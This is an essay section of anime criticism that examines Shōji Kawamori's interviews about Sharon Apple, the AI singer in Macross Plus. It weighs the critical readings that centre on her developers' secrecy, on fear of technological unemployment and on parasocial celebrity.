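The case against Sharon's makers is based on the plot, and Shōji Kawamori has said little to support it. In thirteen interviews and public question sessions between 1995 and 2026, he never mentioned Marge, the chip or how Sharon's developers behaved. He talked mostly about audiences and about what people will have left to do as machines take over their work.

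### Loving a picture

The earliest source is an October 1995 interview, which Zimmerit published in translation. When asked whether a virtual idol was realistically possible, Kawamori said yes. He added that he had "zero intention" of presenting one as a novelty and had made the story as though virtual idols already existed.

He then compared Sharon with animation itself and wondered how people empathise with drawn pictures. The interviewer suggested that loving something without a physical form was a way to approach religious faith, and Kawamori agreed. He said that an anime character is still a picture however good the voice actor is, and that people feel a great deal for manga characters even though manga has no voices. He called this a human mystery and said he didn't mean it in a bad way. On this account, Sharon's fans respond to a hologram much as Kawamori's own viewers respond to a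 drawing.

Asked in that interview how the story related to the real world, he named the end of the Cold War, the Gulf War, and progress in computers and virtual reality. He did not mention AI anywhere in the interview. He also said he would like to work in an entirely new medium, and when the interviewer replied "Like Sharon", he said "Exactly". So at the time he saw Sharon partly as a kind of entertainment he would have liked to help invent.

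### AI, drones and mind control

By 2016 Kawamori was describing her origin differently. In T-ONO's *Shoji Kawamori Interview @ Anime Expo 2016*, which credits a transcriber but no interpreter, he said he created Sharon because AI was "rapidly evolving" at the time, and that he had not started from the concept of a virtual diva. He also said he had built the shift from piloted aircraft to drones into *Macross Plus*.

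Both accounts can be true, since the 1995 interviewer asked about virtual idols, not AI. But the 2016 version is a memory more than twenty years old, and the interview from the time of the film doesn't confirm it.

At the same convention, Zac Bertschy of Anime News Network asked whether Kawamori's next series had a message. Kawamori said that AI had moved out of science fiction and was taking over the roles people play, which forced him to think "what can humans really do?" The question concerned the new series, not Sharon. He named *Earth Girl Arjuna*, an ecological series from 2001, as the work with his strongest message.

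Kawamori made his most direct statement about the theme of *Macross Plus* at Otakon in 2018 (Liu 2018, *Macross Creator Shoji Kawamori*). He recalled travelling through Chinese villages more than thirty years earlier and meeting cheerful children who had no electricity or television. He loved technology and made television for a living, and the trip left him in "a great dilemma". He said this dilemma had influenced several of his shows, and cited *Macross Plus* as an example because it dealt with mind control and new technology. Liu marks one short reply as given in English, so an interpreter presumably handled the rest.

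The worry in that story is what entertainment technology does to its audience, including people who enjoy it. That worry would apply even if Sharon's developers had been honest and careful.

### A person inside

Osmond interviewed Kawamori in London in September 2019 and asked him about Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer whose voice comes from samples of the voice actor Saki Fujita. Kawamori said his staff had dismissed the idea of fans going crazy over someone like Sharon, but when Miku appeared, he could say "I told you so". He pointed out that Miku also has a person "inside" and found the similarity very interesting. He had felt awkward about her at first but thought her makers were improving her.

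Kawamori's comparison works in that both singers depend on a human being, but it is weaker because they do so in different ways. Fujita provided recordings that others can reuse without her, while Myung has to work through every concert. Fujita's part is also public, whereas Myung's is secret. The comparison leaves out this lie, which is the starting point of the case against Sharon's developers.

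A year later, Kawamori spoke about AI in a Japanese-language academic interview (平林 [Hirabayashi], *河森正治氏インタビュー*). He described studying a Native American hunting method whose teachers guide pupils to find answers through their own experience. He thought such teaching was becoming harder, and that without it people might not be able to preserve their humanity in an age of AI.

Kawamori made his one remark about secrecy in the same interview. He was planning a pavilion for the 2025 World Expo in Osaka and wanted to share information as he worked instead of building everything in secret, because open-source methods and collective knowledge were spreading. He did not connect this with the Sharon Apple project.

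### An AI singer and a missed forecast

Kawamori sounded less sure of the future in a 2023 interview at Otakon, which Ani-Gamers published in 2026 as *Shoji Kawamori and Hidetaka Tenjin Talk Macross in the US, AI*. He was not speaking English, judging by an editor's note about an approximate translation. He said that at the time of *Macross Plus*, thinking about the future had come as naturally as breathing, but that so much had changed in the two or three years before the interview that he no longer knew what tomorrow would look like. He thought education would have to change, and that people now had to ask what they could do that AI could not.

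In 2024 Kawamori applied the worry to his own trade, telling an Anime Expo audience that AI might make it harder to persuade people to learn 2D drawing, according to *From Macross to Scooters* (Dong, 2024).

At an Anime NYC press round table the same year, a reporter asked Kawamori what questions he had meant to raise about AI in *Macross Plus* and in *Last Hope*, a 2018 series about monsters that form when organisms fuse with AI. According to Comics Beat, he replied that he had never expected AI to develop so quickly. In the 1990s he and his colleagues thought it would replace people only in simple tasks, and he "didn't predict the same would happen in creative fields".

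That is strange coming from the creator of an AI pop star. It also seems at odds with his 2018 remark to Liu that AI's encroachment on human life had been "pretty obvious" when he made *Macross Plus*.

On one reading, Sharon isn't creative by herself. Her feelings come from Myung, so for most of the story the machine lacks the part that Kawamori did not expect machines to take over. At the round table he said that AI's answers were becoming more human-like but still lacked emotion, which is a fair description of Sharon before the chip.

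This answer covers only part of the plot, because Sharon later performs without Myung in front of a huge audience. So Kawamori had imagined an independent AI performer, even if he didn't expect to see one soon. He says he did foresee an audience devoted to an artificial star. People can love an artificial singer whether or not a human supplies the art, so he could be right about the fans even if he was wrong about creative work.

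Another reporter at the table asked whether Sharon had set the precedent for VTubers, online entertainers who appear as animated characters. Kawamori didn't know whether she had influenced them, but he again recalled colleagues saying it would never happen. Anime Corner's *Shoji Kawamori on Macross and More* prints this answer at greater length than Comics Beat does, and in different words. The meaning is the same, but the different wording is a reason not to base an argument on any single phrase in his English interviews.

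### *Labyrinth* and the tech entrepreneur

In interviews from 2025 and 2026, Kawamori promotes *Labyrinth*, a film about a timid girl, Shiori, who finds herself inside a smartphone while a bolder double takes over her life. Shiori and her double resemble Myung and Sharon, although Kawamori doesn't say so. At the Tokyo film festival, he told Eisenbeis in *Crafting a Film About Social Media-Induced Trauma* that the double is the self people show online, which conflicts with the one they keep private. He spoke about the pressures of social media, not AI.

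Kawamori came closest to discussing developers in December 2025, when he spoke through an interpreter in Malaysia. In *Labyrinth*, tech entrepreneur Suguru Kagami wants to connect human minds with smartphones. According to Anime Trending's *To Macross' Shoji Kawamori, The Smartphone Is as Awe-inspiring as a Giant* (2025), Kawamori was inspired by global IT start-ups and how quickly they acted on their ideas. He wouldn't name a model for Kagami and said only that the character had traits common among the leaders of top IT companies.

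Kawamori didn't call speed a fault, though critics of AI developers do. He was also describing a character he created some thirty years after Marge, so the remark is weak evidence about *Macross Plus*.

When *Labyrinth* reached American cinemas in May 2026, Kawamori again talked about the people who use technology. He told Nguyen, in *Shoji Kawamori on Smartphones, Giant Robots, and the Hidden Power*, that a smartphone might have more power than a giant robot, and that most people don't realise the danger in technology's allure. In *Macross Creator Shoji Kawamori Talks New Movie Labyrinth, Surprising Anime Fans*, he repeated to Treese the story of his doubting staff, this time saying they had "totally laughed in my face" at the idea of people bowing down to idols on a computer. This version is more vivid than the one he told in 2019, and he is the only source for the story.

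Kawamori's silence about Marge is weak evidence of what he intended. None of these interviewers asked about Marge, most of the interviews were short, and Kawamori may have said more in Japanese. Keiko Nobumoto, who wrote the screenplay, may have had her own view of the character. The developer reading can still be a good account of the plot, but it can't be attributed to Kawamori.

### Pilots and a singer out of work

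In the third edition of *The Anime Encyclopedia* (2015), Jonathan Clements and Helen McCarthy see a fear of technological unemployment in the story. An unmanned fighter is about to replace the two test pilots, and advances in AI threaten Myung's place as the human creative force behind Sharon.

Reading the story as one about replacement explains why it has two plots, since the cancelled contest and the chip are then two versions of the same event. If *Macross Plus* were only about how Sharon's makers behaved, Project Super Nova would mostly be a way of bringing the pilots to Earth. Isamu's theft of the YF-19 also makes more sense as a response to being replaced, because he doesn't yet know that Sharon is dangerous when he sets out to beat the drone that took his job.

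Guld's death also fits, because he can match the Ghost X-9 only by accelerating so hard that it kills him. Kawamori had seen the advantage of uncrewed flight during a research trip to Florida, where he watched a weather satellite launch. He said in the 1995 interview that the rocket could accelerate at 20 g because it carried no crew, and that it made the space shuttle look like a slug.

In 2016, Kawamori was still working on how a pilot could compete with a drone. He told T-ONO that at the current rate a pilot could not beat one, so he had music sharpen the pilots' abilities in *Macross Delta*, a later series.

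The reading fits Myung less well. She doesn't know about the chip, so she can't fear it, and she hates the work it takes from her. Marge isn't trying to save money on her wages either. Myung's singing does save Isamu at the end, which suggests that a human performer can still do something Sharon can't, but by then the story isn't much concerned with her job.

Clements and McCarthy also find it ironic that the publicity for a story about machines displacing people emphasized its computer graphics. In 1995 Kawamori said he had wanted the graphics partly for their contrast with hand-drawn animation, so he wasn't simply using them to replace artists. In 2024 he worried about the future of 2D drawing, which makes the irony more personal.

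### The star and her fans

In his SFE entry, Piotr Konieczny focuses more on celebrity. He sees Sharon as "less a conventional malevolent AI" than a symbol of the entertainment industry's power to "colonize inner life". Once she is conscious, her feelings become a catastrophically enlarged version of the parasocial bond, a fan's attachment to a star who doesn't know the fan exists.

This reading explains why Sharon is a pop singer. The story could have taught much the same lessons about secrecy with a secret chip in a power station or a bank, but only a performer already has an audience that wants her to stir its emotions. Sharon's handlers were tracking her audience's emotions before Marge changed anything, and the trance on Earth takes that ordinary commercial aim to an extreme. Konieczny's entry also cross-references vampires where it describes how Sharon's borrowed feelings leave Myung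 hollow, and in his account the industry feeds on the performer as well as the fans.

It also makes better sense of Isamu. He sits in the audience on Eden, and Sharon becomes attached to him. She thinks she knows what he most wants but never asks him. This reverses the usual bond between fan and star, because Sharon is the one intensely attached to somebody she hardly knows.

Of the two critical readings, this one is closer to what Kawamori has said about Sharon herself. In 1995 he asked how people come to love a picture, and in 2018 he described a dilemma about entertainment and its effects. His comments on drones better support the unemployment reading.

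Marge matters little in either reading. In a plot summary, Konieczny writes that Sharon "is enhanced with an illegal chip" but doesn't say who fitted it. Sharon was already a star, and Myung already exhausted, while the concerts were still safe, so a critique of the entertainment industry can't explain why the catastrophe happens on Earth and not on Eden. Fear of unemployment doesn't explain the timing either, since the military replaces its pilots by an official decision and the X-9 attacks only after Sharon takes it over. In the developer reading, Marge's hidden chip explains the timing.
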